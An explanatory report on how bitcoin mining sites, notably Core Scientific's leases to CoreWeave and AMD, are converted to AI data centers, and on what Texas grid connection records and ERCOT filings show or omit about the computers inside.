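# Bitcoin mining sites converted to AI computing, and what their power records leave out

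## Mining, cloud and AI computing as users of electricity

Bitcoin mining, cloud computing and artificial intelligence all depend on buildings full of computers, each of which draws a great deal of electricity at a single point on the grid. Since 2024 many bitcoin mining companies have converted sites to AI computing. One of them, the American miner Core Scientific, has contracted much of its capacity to the AI cloud company CoreWeave. A conversion replaces the computers and much of the equipment around them, but the grid connection can stay the same, and often the customer name on the account can too.

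That matters to anyone outside the industry who wants to know how much AI computing exists and where it is, because large electricity supplies are documented and the computers mostly are not. Whether outsiders can use those records to tell a mine from an ordinary data center or an AI training cluster depends first on how each kind of site uses power.

### Three kinds of site

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users keep a shared ledger of payments without a central bank. Miners compete to add the next batch of payments to the ledger. A mining computer combines the batch with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash function, a fixed calculation whose output nobody can predict without running it. If the output falls below a threshold, the miner adds the batch and collects new bitcoin and fees. Nearly every attempt fails, and the computer then changes the number and tries again,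 trillions of times a second on a current machine. Miners use ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), which can compute only this hash and cannot train or run AI models or serve web pages.

A conventional cloud data center rents out general-purpose computing and storage. Most of its servers run on central processing units (CPUs), the ordinary processors found in any computer. CoreWeave's *Prospectus* for its March 2025 public share offering lists e-commerce, web hosting and databases as typical uses of such clouds. Demand follows users' habits, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the sum of millions of independent requests, which rises and falls smoothly over the day. The paper adds that these sites were typically smaller than 100 megawatts (MW) before AI.

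AI clusters consist of accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many small calculations in parallel. They are used mainly for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by repeatedly passing data through the model and adjusting the parameters each time. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A training job typically occupies thousands of accelerators at once for several days to several months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

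The buildings differ most visibly in how they remove heat. Huang, Deb and Zareipour (2026), in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*, put a traditional rack, the standard cabinet that holds servers, at 7 to 10 kilowatts and an AI rack at 30 to 100. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* puts Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin NVL72 system at 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack. Air cooling is enough for a conventional rack, but at the newer densities operators pipe liquid to the chips. Mines can use much simpler cooling because mining machines tolerate warm air and do not need to be packed tightly. Large fans pull outside air through a shed, though some miners immerse their machines in liquid.

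The network links differ even more. A mining machine needs to receive the current batch and, very rarely, to send back a winning number. It does not need to exchange data with the machine beside it, so a modest internet connection can serve a whole building. Conventional clouds need fast, duplicated links to their users. In a large training job, the accelerators have to combine their partial results continually, which requires extensive cabling inside the hall. CoreWeave estimates that one cluster of 32,000 GPUs may take about 600 miles of fiber and 80,000 fiber connections. Inference can usually run on smaller groups of closely linked accelerators, but its outside links matter more because users are waiting for answers.

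A Bitcoin miner who loses power for an hour loses an hour's income but no work in progress, because each hash is independent of the one before it. Many mines can therefore do without backup power for the mining machines. Cloud operators need backup because their customers run shops and databases, and AI data centers typically have it too. Huang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which an uninterruptible power supply bridges the first moments of an outage and generators, historically diesel, take over if it lasts. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes AI sites designed to switch to backup at even minor grid disturbances. A sudden switch can remove a large load from the grid at once. Bashir and colleagues recount that in July 2024 a single transmission fault in Northern Virginia took roughly 1,500 MW of data center load off the system within seconds.

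Training tolerates interruption somewhat better than this equipment suggests. Operators periodically save the state of a training job as a checkpoint, and after a stoppage they resume from the last one. They lose the work done since that checkpoint, and their expensive machines sit idle during the stoppage. These losses, more than any technical obstacle, make an AI operator slower than a miner to switch off when electricity prices are high.

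Cryptocurrency mines and AI data centers look more alike from the grid than from inside the building. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a body of power-system engineers, treats cryptocurrency mines and data centers together as large loads that connect through power electronics and can ramp up or down within seconds. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan*, from the organization responsible for grid reliability in North America, puts cryptocurrency and AI under one heading, data centers. This grouping makes sense for reliability engineers but is less helpful to someone counting AI chips.

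### From the grid connection to the computers

A site's *approved capacity* is the most power it is allowed to draw under its grid connection agreement. A site approved for 100 MW, for example, may run below that limit for years.

Not all of the 100 MW can reach the computers. Pumps, fans and chillers use some of it, and transformers and power supplies lose some as heat. The power left for the computers is called *IT power*. The usual measure of the overhead is *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. At a PUE of 1.25, the 100 MW connection supports 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80 MW of IT power. A mine with little cooling beyond fans might have a PUE of 1.05, which would leave about 95 MW for its machines. PUE is an average over a period, commonly a year, so the site with a PUE of 1.25 may have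 less than 80 MW for its computers on a hot afternoon, when the chillers use more power. Companies announce some sites by total power and others by IT power, so a press release that doesn't specify which could list the same site as either 100 MW or 80 MW.

If the company then fills the site with AI servers whose rated maximums add up to 80 MW, they will seldom all reach their maximum at once. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the average draw of individual servers during large training runs at 70 to 80 percent of their rated maximum. At that rate the servers would draw 56 to 64 MW and, at the same PUE, the whole site would draw 70 to 80 MW at the meter. The meter stores readings at fixed intervals, perhaps every fifteen minutes or every hour, and the record of these readings is the site's *load curve*.

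*Curtailment* is a deliberate reduction in electricity use in response to prices, a contract or a grid operator's order. For example, the site's operator might cut its load to 15 MW for two hours when the price of electricity jumps. The cut appears as a notch on the load curve, but a broken transformer could leave a notch of much the same shape.

### Installed equipment and use

The comparison so far has failed to distinguish between the machines installed at a site and what those machines are doing in a given week.

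Bitcoin mining and AI computing use different equipment. The ASICs used for mining cannot train a model, whatever software they run. To convert a hall, the owner has to replace them with accelerators and usually has to change the cooling and cabling described above. This refit is slow and involves suppliers and builders. If a hall is correctly described as holding only ASICs, the description remains accurate until a refit takes place.

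Training, inference and other GPU work, such as rendering images or running scientific simulations, are different uses of the same hardware. An operator can stop a training job and have the same accelerators answering users' requests within minutes, without moving any equipment in or out. This is an ordinary commercial feature. CoreWeave sells software that lets customers run training and inference jobs side by side on one cluster, and presents the ability to shift between them as a basic requirement of an AI cloud. Even an accurate statement that a cluster was running inference in March therefore doesn't show what it was running in April.

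The purpose a cluster was built for is evidence of how it is used, though not strong evidence. Huang and colleagues note that owners commonly build AI data centers for either training or inference. Bashir and colleagues list the two as separate classes of site, with training campuses running from hundreds of megawatts up to 10,000 and inference sites in the hundreds. But the specialization lies mostly in location and in the network between the machines. A site with low-bandwidth links between its accelerators would be a poor place for a very large training run, while one with the best links can also run inference well, and its owner has good reason to use it that way between training runs.

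### GPU mining and the origin of CoreWeave

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, was an exception to the claim that mining and AI use different equipment. For years, people mined it on graphics cards (GPUs), the same broad type of chip that trains AI models. GPUs were well suited to Ethereum's mining calculation, which relied heavily on computer memory because its designers wanted to reduce the advantage of special-purpose chips. In September 2022, in a change known as the Merge, Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which holders of the currency confirm transactions by putting some of it at stake.

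CoreWeave started in cryptocurrency mining. In a 2021 blog post quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, chief executive Michael Intrator recalls buying a first GPU in 2016 and using it to mine a block of Ethereum in a Manhattan office. The company was founded in 2017 and, according to Fortune (2025), was originally called Atlantic Crypto. Fortune (2024) reports that its three founders were commodities traders whose hobby became a company that mined with Nvidia GPUs, and then a cloud company that rented GPUs out.

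CoreWeave's mining and cloud businesses overlapped. The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum, but its post-Merge AI focus now has it* (2025) recounts that the company was already providing computing for AI before the Merge. It didn't stop mining until September 30, 2022. That year, mining and related services for other miners brought in $9.7 million, which CoreWeave reports separately from the $15.8 million from its continuing cloud business. The company says it mined with its own "computing capacity". A visitor to one of its halls in August 2022 could have seen racks of Nvidia GPUs without knowing whether they were mining Ethereum or running a customer's model.

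It is less clear how many of the cards were used for both mining and cloud computing. The mining business's accounts include a $4.5 million write-down of its assets in 2022, which suggests that much of the mining equipment lost its value when mining ended, rather than moving to the cloud business. That would fit the different needs of the two uses. Mining GPUs can run in cheap frames on slow connections, but a few thousand GPUs set up that way do not make a training cluster. A site's cabling, as well as its chips, therefore helps show what the site is used for.

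ASICs built for mining cannot do AI computing, but GPUs can do both. GPU mining has been unlikely since the Merge because operators can earn far more by using GPUs for AI, though the chips can still mine some smaller currencies. If a currency suited to GPUs became lucrative again, an operator could switch an AI cluster to mining on short notice. At the bitcoin sites that companies are now converting, the type of chip still distinguishes mining from AI computing, because bitcoin miners use ASICs.

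### Why look at power records at all

A truck can deliver several million dollars' worth of AI accelerators to an unmarked building without the delivery appearing in any public record, but the electricity used by large AI sites is much harder to hide. Bashir and colleagues put current AI training campuses at 300 MW or more, with sites of 2,000 MW already partly in operation. For comparison, all of California uses 30,000 to 40,000 MW on a typical day. A company with many smaller sites can also be a large electricity customer. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave was running more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers on over 360 MW, and had contracts for about 1,300 MW in total.

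A supply of that size requires engineering studies and usually a substation, and the grid company wants a signed agreement before it builds anything. Much of this happens long before the computers arrive, so the documents can give early notice of a site before it is built. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* puts the wait for a grid connection at more than five years in some regions. The wait also explains the interest in miners, who already have their connections. "The only place where you can get power and size is the miners," Brett Knoblauch, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, told Weiss (2025), in *CoreWeave’s $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific provides an AI road map*. He added that companies like Google or Amazon might doubt whether miners could turn their simpler facilities into AI data centers.

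Power records will miss some sites, because the wait for a grid connection also leads some developers to arrange their own generation off the grid. A large AI cluster on the grid needs a large power supply, but meter data give little basis for inferring the cluster from the supply. Utilities have operated for a century without needing to know what their customers do, and according to Bashir and colleagues, the meter does not show them which devices are drawing power or why.

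## How mining sites become AI data centers

A mining company that converts a site to AI keeps the land, the substation, the grid connection and often its electricity contract. It removes the mining machines and builds most of what an AI tenant needs, including halls, liquid cooling, backup power and fiber. The tenant brings its own accelerators. In this arrangement, which the data center industry calls *colocation*, one company runs the building and another owns the computers in it.

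### From mine to data center

The grid connection would be the hardest thing for a newcomer to get. Core Scientific estimates in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) that a conventional large data center takes 18 to 24 months or longer from choosing a site to turning on the power, not counting the wait for a grid connection. A miner has already been through that wait but still has to build the data center.

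Core Scientific's sites get electricity through dedicated substations owned by the power supplier, the local utility or the company itself. Its contracts cover both firm supply and interruptible supply, which the supplier can cut off under agreed conditions. Interruptible power suits a miner better than an AI tenant, who is likely to want firm power or enough backup to keep running during cuts. A converted site may therefore keep its connection but need a new supply contract. The grid company may also need to approve some changes.

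A conversion begins with design drawings and equipment orders while the mining machines are still running. High-voltage transformers, generators, advanced cooling systems and switchgear (which switches and protects electrical circuits) can take 12 to 18 months or longer to arrive, and the mine can keep earning money in the meantime.

Mining also helps the owner meet its obligations to the utility. Core Scientific reports that utilities increasingly ask large customers for collateral and a minimum monthly demand, and sometimes for a minimum level of use, partly to stop them from reserving power they don't need yet. An owner that stopped mining a year before the tenant arrived might have to pay for electricity it wasn't using. Core Scientific plans to mine at sites under conversion only to meet existing power commitments or to honor a few remaining hosting contracts with other miners.

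When the owner needs the space or the power, it switches the mining machines off and sells them or moves them elsewhere. It also has to change much of the building, adding pipes, pumps, heat exchangers and outdoor cooling units, then batteries, generators and fiber. According to *CoinShares 2026 Report* (Butterfill, 2026), a review of the mining industry by the investment company CoinShares, Core Scientific had to restate its accounts because it had wrongly capitalized assets that it was already committed to removing.

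Finally, the owner connects the new hall to power, tests it and hands it over. The tenant installs its racks, and the owner starts charging rent.

### What a conversion costs

By Butterfill's estimate, each megawatt of AI infrastructure costs roughly $8 million to $15 million, while a megawatt of mining infrastructure costs between $700,000 and $1 million. At those rates, a 100 MW mine would cost $70 million to $100 million, and an AI data center of the same size would cost $800 million to $1.5 billion.

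Core Scientific's estimate falls in the middle of the AI range. The company has leased about 530 MW to the chip maker AMD and expects to spend $11 million to $12 million per megawatt on the buildings, according to MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. The estimate presumably excludes the accelerators, which would add much more to the cost, because colocation customers supply their own computers.

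Converting a mine mainly saves the owner years of waiting for power. The old building itself is worth little by comparison. Even if an owner could reuse everything in a mine that had cost $1 million per megawatt, the saving would be at most an eighth of the cost of the cheapest AI site in Butterfill's range.

Miners are willing to spend this much because the rent is high and lasts for years. Core Scientific (2026) reports that AMD's leases run for 15 years and could bring in more than $14 billion. That is about $1.8 million per megawatt per year, which would cover the construction cost in six to seven years, before interest and running costs. Mining had become much less attractive by comparison. Butterfill reports that the price of bitcoin fell from about $124,500 in early October 2025 to about $86,000 at the end of December. In the same quarter, listed miners spent an average of about $80,000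 in cash to produce each coin.

Few miners can pay for construction out of their income. In the third quarter of 2026, Core Scientific took in $233 million and spent $985 million on land, buildings and equipment (Core Scientific, 2026). Its long-term debt had risen from about $1.1 billion at the end of 2025 to $4.3 billion.

Butterfill warns that the shift to AI may not be permanent, since some operators could reconsider if mining became much more profitable. This seems plausible for sites that owners have not yet rebuilt. But an owner seems unlikely to put mining machines in a hall that cost $11 million per megawatt, especially while a tenant has a lease of 12 or 15 years.

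Some mining sites are poor candidates for conversion. The mining company MARA has placed containers of mining machines at small sites of about 10 MW at the edges of the energy network, where power can be cheap but intermittent. Butterfill considers such sites incompatible with AI work that has to run almost continuously.

### Core Scientific and CoreWeave

From 2019 to 2022, well before their AI leases, Core Scientific hosted thousands of CoreWeave's GPUs in its data centers. CoreWeave was still mining Ethereum for most of that time.

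Core Scientific and CoreWeave's first AI contract used a leased building in Austin, Texas, rather than a converted mine. In February 2024, Core Scientific agreed to provide up to 16 MW there, and the company said at the time that the building had formerly housed Hewlett Packard. Core Scientific (2024) reports that it delivered the full 16 MW by the end of March, more than 30 days ahead of schedule. The building's history probably helped. Data Center Dynamics' *CoreWeave to lease 16MW of data center space from cryptominer Core Scientific* reports that Hewlett Packard had used it for its hosting business, including high-performance computing.

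A much larger contract, for about 200 MW over 12 years, followed in June 2024. CoreWeave then took up several options to lease more, bringing the total to about 590 MW by early 2025. Much of this capacity is in new buildings rather than converted mining halls. MarketBeat reports that Core Scientific's chief operating officer, Matt Brown, described five construction projects for CoreWeave on a call with investors in March 2026. Two of them, at Denton, Texas, and Marble, North Carolina, extend existing sites. The other three, one at Muskogee, Oklahoma, and two at Dalton, Georgia, are greenfield projects, built on undeveloped land.

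In 2025, CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific in a deal valued at about $9 billion, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected it on October 30, according to Butterfill. Articles from before the vote, including Weiss's, can make the purchase seem complete or still pending. Core Scientific kept building for CoreWeave after the deal collapsed, according to Structure Research's *Core Scientific reports 3Q25 results* (2025). The purchase would have made CoreWeave the owner of the sites without any machines being moved. Instead, CoreWeave remains a tenant and Core Scientific holds the power supply agreements, so CoreWeave need not appear in a utility's customer records.

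The leased capacity came into service quickly in 2026. MarketBeat reports that Core Scientific was billing CoreWeave for 120 MW at the start of the year. The company's quarterly results give 225 MW at the end of March, 395 MW at the end of June and 485 MW at the end of September. Core Scientific expects to deliver the remaining 100 MW or so by early 2027. CryptoPotato's *Core Scientific to Exit Bitcoin Mining by 2027* (2026) reports that this remaining capacity was already in final testing in November.

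Until the spring, Core Scientific also reported how much capacity it had *energized*. In March 2026 it had energized about 350 MW but was billing for only about 200 MW. On the March call, according to MarketBeat, managers explained that energized capacity has power delivered to it and is generally within 90 days of billing. Billing had passed 350 MW by the end of June, which fits that description. Chief executive Adam Sullivan said on the same call that the company would from then on report megawatts when billing began, so the third-quarter announcement leads with the 485 MW billed. The energized total was probably somewhat higher by then, given the tests on the remaining capacity.

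Billed megawatts do not measure electricity use. According to Core Scientific's annual report, colocation leases often require customers to pay for their capacity whether or not they use it. CoreWeave could therefore owe full rent on a hall with half its racks empty.

Core Scientific has scaled back its mining over the same period. It operated about 171,100 mining machines at the end of 2024, including some owned by customers, and about 151,400 a year later. By the end of September 2026, it had nearly 50 percent fewer online than at the end of 2025, according to CryptoPotato. Mining brought in most of the company's revenue in 2025, but colocation accounted for $215 million of its $233 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

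### Four forms of conversion

Conversions differ in how much of the old mine survives and in whether mining stops before the AI work starts.

At Prince George, British Columbia, the mining company IREN replaced the ASICs in its air-cooled halls with GPUs. This is the least disruptive way to convert a site, and it may leave little trace outside because the building and power connection stay the same. It works only for accelerators that air can cool, and the newest systems need liquid cooling. For those, IREN is expanding its site at Childress, Texas, where Butterfill reports plans for up to 200 MW of liquid-cooled GPUs.

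Core Scientific plans to convert its mining site in Pecos, Texas, to AI, as part of a plan to convert all its power capacity within three years. The site has a 300 MW supply from the utility Texas-New Mexico Power. In the spring of 2026, the company was constructing a 431,000-square-foot, 185 MW building there, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Core Scientific, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Pecos is separate from the five facilities the company was building for CoreWeave.

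The 185 MW building at Pecos may need almost all of the site's original 300 MW grid connection. At the end of 2025, Core Scientific's ten sites had 1,426 MW of gross capacity from utilities, but the company counted only 920 MW, or about 65 percent, as leasable to customers. If the 185 MW is leasable capacity and the same ratio holds at Pecos, the building would require about 287 MW from the grid. Mining would then have to shrink as the new building filled up, even if the old halls remained. Core Scientific also plans to enlarge the campus to 1,500 MW, which would require far more power than the original connection provides.

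TeraWulf has run mining machines and hosted AI computing at the same site, Lake Mariner in New York State. Butterfill reports that 39 MW of IT power for AI was online there by March 2026. In the last quarter of 2025, AI and other high-performance computing brought in 27 percent of TeraWulf's revenue, and mining brought in most of the rest. A mixed site may be partway through a conversion that takes years, as the owner builds one AI hall after another, or the owner may have planned the mix from the start. When Core Scientific took over the Austin building in 2024, Sullivan told Data Center Dynamics that it would serve both bitcoin mining and GPU cloud computing.

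A site can also sit idle between mining and AI computing, as Hyperscale Data's site in Dowagiac, Michigan, did. In June 2026 the company was running about 30 MW there and expected to wind down its mining over several months as AI computing came online, according to Asianet Newsable's *Another Bitcoin Miner Is Pivoting Fully To AI*. But after the future tenant inspected the site, the two companies agreed to end mining immediately. Hyperscale Data (2026) announced on September 2 that every mining machine there was off by September 1.

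Hyperscale Data expects the first 10 MW of AI capacity in December, according to Asianet Newsable's *Hyperscale Data Sells Last Bitcoin, Abandons $100M BTC Treasury Plan*. That leaves the site with neither mining nor AI computing to power for at least three months. This gap could grow longer, because the company plans to spend more than $100 million on the site and has warned of substantial doubt about its ability to stay in business. The initial AI contract covers only 20 MW, so the site could draw less power than it did as a mine even when the tenant has all 20 MW running.

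Core Scientific plans to stop mining by the end of December 2026, but AMD's first halls are due in the first half of 2027 and the last during 2028. Unless the company finds another use for the capacity, some of its sites could draw very little power for months.

### Other operators

Miners' announcements often mix capacity that is already running, capacity leased to a customer, and capacity the company only hopes to build. The table separates them. The figures for TeraWulf, Hut 8 and Cipher come from Butterfill's March 2026 report and may well be out of date, given that Core Scientific's billed capacity more than doubled in the next six months.

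| Operator | AI capacity in operation | Under contract, not yet in operation | Planned or optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf (March 2026) | 39 MW of IT power at Lake Mariner | Part of $12.8 billion in signed contracts | About 2,900 MW in all, at five sites |
| Hut 8 (March 2026) | None yet at River Bend, Louisiana | 245 MW at River Bend, with the first hall due in early 2027 | – |
| Cipher (March 2026) | None earning revenue | Agreement with the AI cloud company Fluidstack, worth several billion dollars | 300 MW site at Barber Lake |
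| Hyperscale Data (November 2026) | None yet in Michigan | 20 MW, with the first 10 MW due in December | Customer's option on 32 MW; about 340 MW anticipated at the site |
| Core Scientific (November 2026), for comparison | 485 MW billed | About 100 MW for CoreWeave and 530 MW for AMD | About 1,900 MW reserved for AMD |

The last column has the largest and least certain numbers. Hyperscale Data's 340 MW is more than ten times what the Michigan site was using in June, and the company says it depends on successfully developing the planned supply. AMD has exclusive rights to reserve the 1,900 MW at Core Scientific but has not yet contracted for any of it. TeraWulf's 2,900 MW is the total capacity of its sites after expansion, so it can't be compared directly with the 39 MW of IT power in the first column.

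Contract values are also hard to convert into megawatts. Hut 8's lease with Fluidstack at River Bend is worth $7 billion over 15 years for 245 MW, or about $1.9 million per megawatt per year. That rate could be used to estimate the megawatts behind TeraWulf's $12.8 billion in contracts, but the result would depend heavily on the length of the leases and on who pays for the electricity.

Keel, formerly Bitfarms, has spent $52 million on expanding into high-performance computing, according to a headline in TheEnergyMag's *The Great Bitcoin Mining Power Shift* (2026). It funded this partly by selling bitcoin and its Latin American assets. At Butterfill's rates, $52 million would pay for 3.5 to 6.5 MW of finished AI capacity, though a company can also spend that money on land, design work and deposits for a much larger site.

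## What a grid connection record contains

Owners are converting several Bitcoin mines in Texas to AI computing, including Core Scientific's sites at Denton and Pecos. Before a site in Texas can draw 75 MW or more from the grid, its owner has to describe it to the local utility and to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state. The resulting file contains detailed information about the site's electrical equipment but very little about its computers. ERCOT publishes its rules and blank forms but keeps customers' answers confidential.

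### The request

An owner first applies to the utility that would serve the site. On the *Large Load Electric Service Request* (2026), a form from the Texas utility TCEC, the applicant gives its legal name, any parent company and a brief description of its operations, and ticks a project type: Data Center, AI, Manufacturing, Crypto or Other. The owner of an AI data center could tick either of the first two boxes. The applicant certifies only that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and a correct answer of "Crypto" may no longer be accurate a few years later.

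ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page lists a much longer survey that every large applicant must also complete. The version issued in December has 69 questions (ERCOT, 2025). The customer gives the site's coordinates, its voltage and the point where it joins the network, and attaches a site plan and a diagram of the electrical equipment. The customer also gives the total megawatts, the date it wants power and a ramp schedule, which shows how much load it will add each month or year.

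Most of the remaining questions are about electrical behavior. The customer describes the cooling, reports how the load divides between computers and cooling, and supplies a typical daily load curve. It also has to specify how far and for how long the voltage must fall before the site switches to batteries or generators.

The customer picks the type of load from a drop-down menu and adds a description, including any new technologies and large equipment. Other answers could also give an engineer a good idea of the kind of site. ERCOT asks how much computing the customer could move to a data center outside the Texas grid if the site lost power, and how much and how quickly "machine learning" work will make the load swing. An owner who reports battery backup for all the computers and swings of many megawatts every few seconds is unlikely to be running a mine.

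The survey doesn't cover the model or number of chips. The closest detail ERCOT requires is the manufacturer and model of the power supplies that feed the computers, which the customer must provide when a site needs a study of subsynchronous oscillation. These oscillations are power swings slower than the grid's 60 cycles a second, and they can damage generators. An engineer might recognize a power supply sold for AI racks, but would still have to find out how many racks there were.

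A few years ago, ERCOT collected less than this. In its *Large Load Subsynchronous Survey* (2022), ERCOT asked customers to estimate what percentage of their load was "Power Electronic / Computer", a heading that fits both a mine and an AI cluster, but it did tell them to send an updated form if their plans changed.

### Study, agreement and energization

ERCOT tracks each request in a queue while the transmission company, which owns the high-voltage lines, studies it. The queue has grown to more than 400,000 MW, according to *ERCOT Large Load Modeling Requirements and Model Quality Test* (Kang, 2026). Much of it will presumably never be built, since the highest demand ERCOT had recorded by May 2025 was about 85,500 MW.

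ERCOT (2025) set out the study process in the December edition of its Planning Guide. The transmission company's engineers carry out three main analyses. They check whether the lines can carry the extra power, including when another line or a generator is out of service. They calculate how much current would flow in a short circuit, to make sure the circuit breakers can interrupt it. They also simulate how the grid would recover from a sudden disturbance with the new site connected.

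For the simulation, engineers need a *dynamic load model*, a mathematical description of how the site's power draw would change just after a disturbance. Batteries, power supplies and cooling equipment all affect that response, so a mine and an AI data center of the same size are likely to have different models. But the model describes only how the site draws power from the grid, so engineers can represent a data hall accurately without knowing whether its servers will run a company's databases or train a language model.

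The final reports go only to ERCOT and the affected transmission companies. The customer can request a redacted copy.

Before the site can receive power, the transmission company must confirm that the customer has signed the necessary agreements and provided the money or financial security for the connection. The customer must also acknowledge in writing that it has to keep its demand within the limits in its *load commissioning plan*, the agreed timetable for adding load, and report changes to the "load composition, technology, or parameters". A city-owned utility or a cooperative can instead send ERCOT a letter confirming that it intends to build and connect the site.

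ERCOT must approve the energization request in writing, and the customer's market representative then contacts the control room before the site is switched on (ERCOT, 2025). The transmission company keeps the load commissioning plan up to date until the site reaches its full requested demand. If a mine reached that demand years ago, the updates stopped before its owner considered converting it.

ERCOT has since replaced one-at-a-time studies with studies of many projects together, starting with a group it calls Batch Zero. Under rules that took effect on July 11 (ERCOT, 2026), sites already running enter the batch as existing load, with no further study. ERCOT uses their peak demand figures and does not need to know which machines produce the demand.

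Owners of unbuilt projects face a lot of new paperwork. Depending on their route into the batch, they may have to swear that they control the land, have ordered the equipment that takes longest to deliver or have hired a contractor. One route also requires the owner to swear that it is the end-use customer or, if it is a developer, that it has a long contract with one. A colocation owner that buys the electricity itself might well qualify as the customer without naming its tenant.

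ERCOT can ask for supporting documents and verify sites' readiness until April 2027, and it can remove a project from the batch over a materially false statement. But the owners' statements it checks are mostly about whether a project is likely to go ahead.

### When a connected mine converts

ERCOT's rules do not require a new connection study just because an owner replaces mining machines with AI accelerators. They require one for a new large site, an increase of at least 75 MW in peak demand, or a connection point moved to or added on a different circuit. ERCOT kept these criteria when it introduced Batch Zero. The table applies them, along with the December 2025 rules' requirements for reporting changes, to a site that is already running.

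| Change at a connected site | New connection study? | Notice or new electrical model? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner replaces mining machines with AI accelerators at the same megawatts | No | Yes, if the old model no longer fits |
| Owner raises peak demand by 75 MW or more | Yes | Yes, as part of the new request |
| Owner moves or adds a connection point on a different circuit | Yes | Yes, as part of the new request |
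| Owner installs equipment that reacts differently to voltage dips | Not automatically | Yes, if the old model no longer fits |
| Owner gives up an interruptible supply for a firm one | Not for that reason alone | Depends on the supply contract and any commitments to ERCOT |
| Tenant switches accelerators from training to inference | No | Probably not, because the equipment stays the same |

Most conversions probably make the old model invalid. In an example from ERCOT's survey, a site switches to its batteries when the voltage stays below 70 percent of normal for about a sixtieth of a second, and to its generators if the dip lasts more than a second. A mine without batteries or generators can't respond that way. After installing them, the owner has to notify the utility and supply a new model, which the utility passes to ERCOT.

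The utility's engineers may be able to infer a conversion from the notice, but it contains only electrical information. The owner also has to recognize that the old model no longer fits the site and report this. For projects still going through connection, the transmission company decides whether a substantial change requires a new stability study and explains its decision to ERCOT. The rules for operating sites require the new model but don't mention another study.

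Some older mines may never have supplied a detailed model, because ERCOT's formal process for large connections began only in March 2022, in an interim form. In its *Interim LEL VRT assessment process* (2025), ERCOT partly addressed this gap by asking the owners of data centers and mines of at least 75 MW, including those already running, to complete the survey and update their models. ERCOT called both kinds of site "Large Electronic Loads" (LELs).

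An owner could add 70 MW of AI computing to a mine without reaching ERCOT's 75 MW threshold for a new study, though the local utility might want its own study. Core Scientific's planned expansion at Pecos would be well over the threshold.

Ending the right to interrupt a site's supply is harder to classify because it changes no electrical equipment. Some customers in Batch Zero have signed a commitment to register as controllable loads, whose power draw ERCOT can direct. They would presumably have to revisit that commitment before offering a tenant uninterrupted power. Elsewhere, such a change depends on the supply contract, as it did in Denton.

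### The Denton agreement

Denton, Texas, owns its electric utility and supplies Core Scientific's site under a power purchase agreement. The site started as a bitcoin mine, but Voice of Denton's *New Denton cryptocurrency mining facility promises high revenue, raises environmental impact concerns* reports that public documents called it only a "data center". Those documents would therefore mislead anyone using them to find out when the mine became a data center.

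In August 2024, the city council voted 5–0 to amend the power agreement and the lease so that Core Scientific could install AI computing. Terry Naulty, assistant general manager of the city utility, told the council that AI needed continuous operation and cooling "at all times" (KERA News, 2024). The project required backup generators and heat exchangers, and Core Scientific leased another 2.1 acres, partly to make room for the generators.

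In a second round of changes in November, Core Scientific raised its access to power from 297 MW to 394 MW and its leased land from 31 acres to 78, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Converts Denton Bitcoin Mine to HPC, Secures Expansion Capacity* (2024). The Real Deal's *Core Scientific to convert bitcoin mining site to data center* (2024) reports that upgrades to the transmission system would follow between 2027 and 2029. Data Center Dynamics' *Core Scientific plans to upgrade Denton, Texas data center* reports that the company agreed to pay for the connection equipment.

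The supply arrangement had also changed. After the November vote, KERA News (2024) described a post in which council member Brian Beck said the site was now a firm load instead of a variable one. That would let the city contract directly for solar and wind power to cover it.

Under the present rules, the extra 97 MW would require an ERCOT study, but converting the original 297 MW would not. Yet the council amended the power agreement in August, before it approved the increase, which suggests that the need for continuous power was reason enough to change the contract.

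Denton's conversion is unusually well documented because elected officials had to vote on it. Even so, mining and AI do not appear in the November agenda item from the City of Denton (2024), which lists the two parties and "Amendment number four" to their power agreement. Reporters and council members supplied those details. A mine that buys its power from a private company may never have to put its contract before a council.

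### Who labels a project "crypto" or "data center"

ERCOT publishes totals by type of project. In December 2025, data centers made up 72.9 percent of the about 226,000 MW in its queue, cryptocurrency mines 8.8 percent, and projects combining the two 1.2 percent (Wang, 2025, *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*).

These labels describe what applicants intend to build, and an applicant may choose one years before any computers arrive. In a long-range forecast, the label can reach the grid operator through another company. Texas Scorecard reports that the categories "crypto mining" and "non-crypto data centers" in one ERCOT forecast came from submissions by transmission and distribution companies. The submissions were for a regional transmission plan, which estimates how much power each area will need. Whether a non-crypto data center holds ordinary cloud servers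 or AI accelerators makes little difference to that estimate.

ERCOT has a practical reason to separate mines from other loads, because their demand can change abruptly with the price of electricity. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) describes a machine-learning system that ERCOT built to forecast large flexible loads, most of them mines. If a mine becomes an AI data center that runs day and night, forecasters should eventually notice that its demand has changed, but they might correct the forecast and leave the site labeled as a mine.

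Butler's figures for February 2025 list 3,700 MW for mines, 1,400 MW for data centers, and 23,954 MW of "Unknown NOIE Demand". NOIEs are city utilities and cooperatives that have not opened their customers to retail competition, and their total presumably includes homes and shops as well as large sites. Denton owns its utility, so Core Scientific's site there may be in the unknown category.

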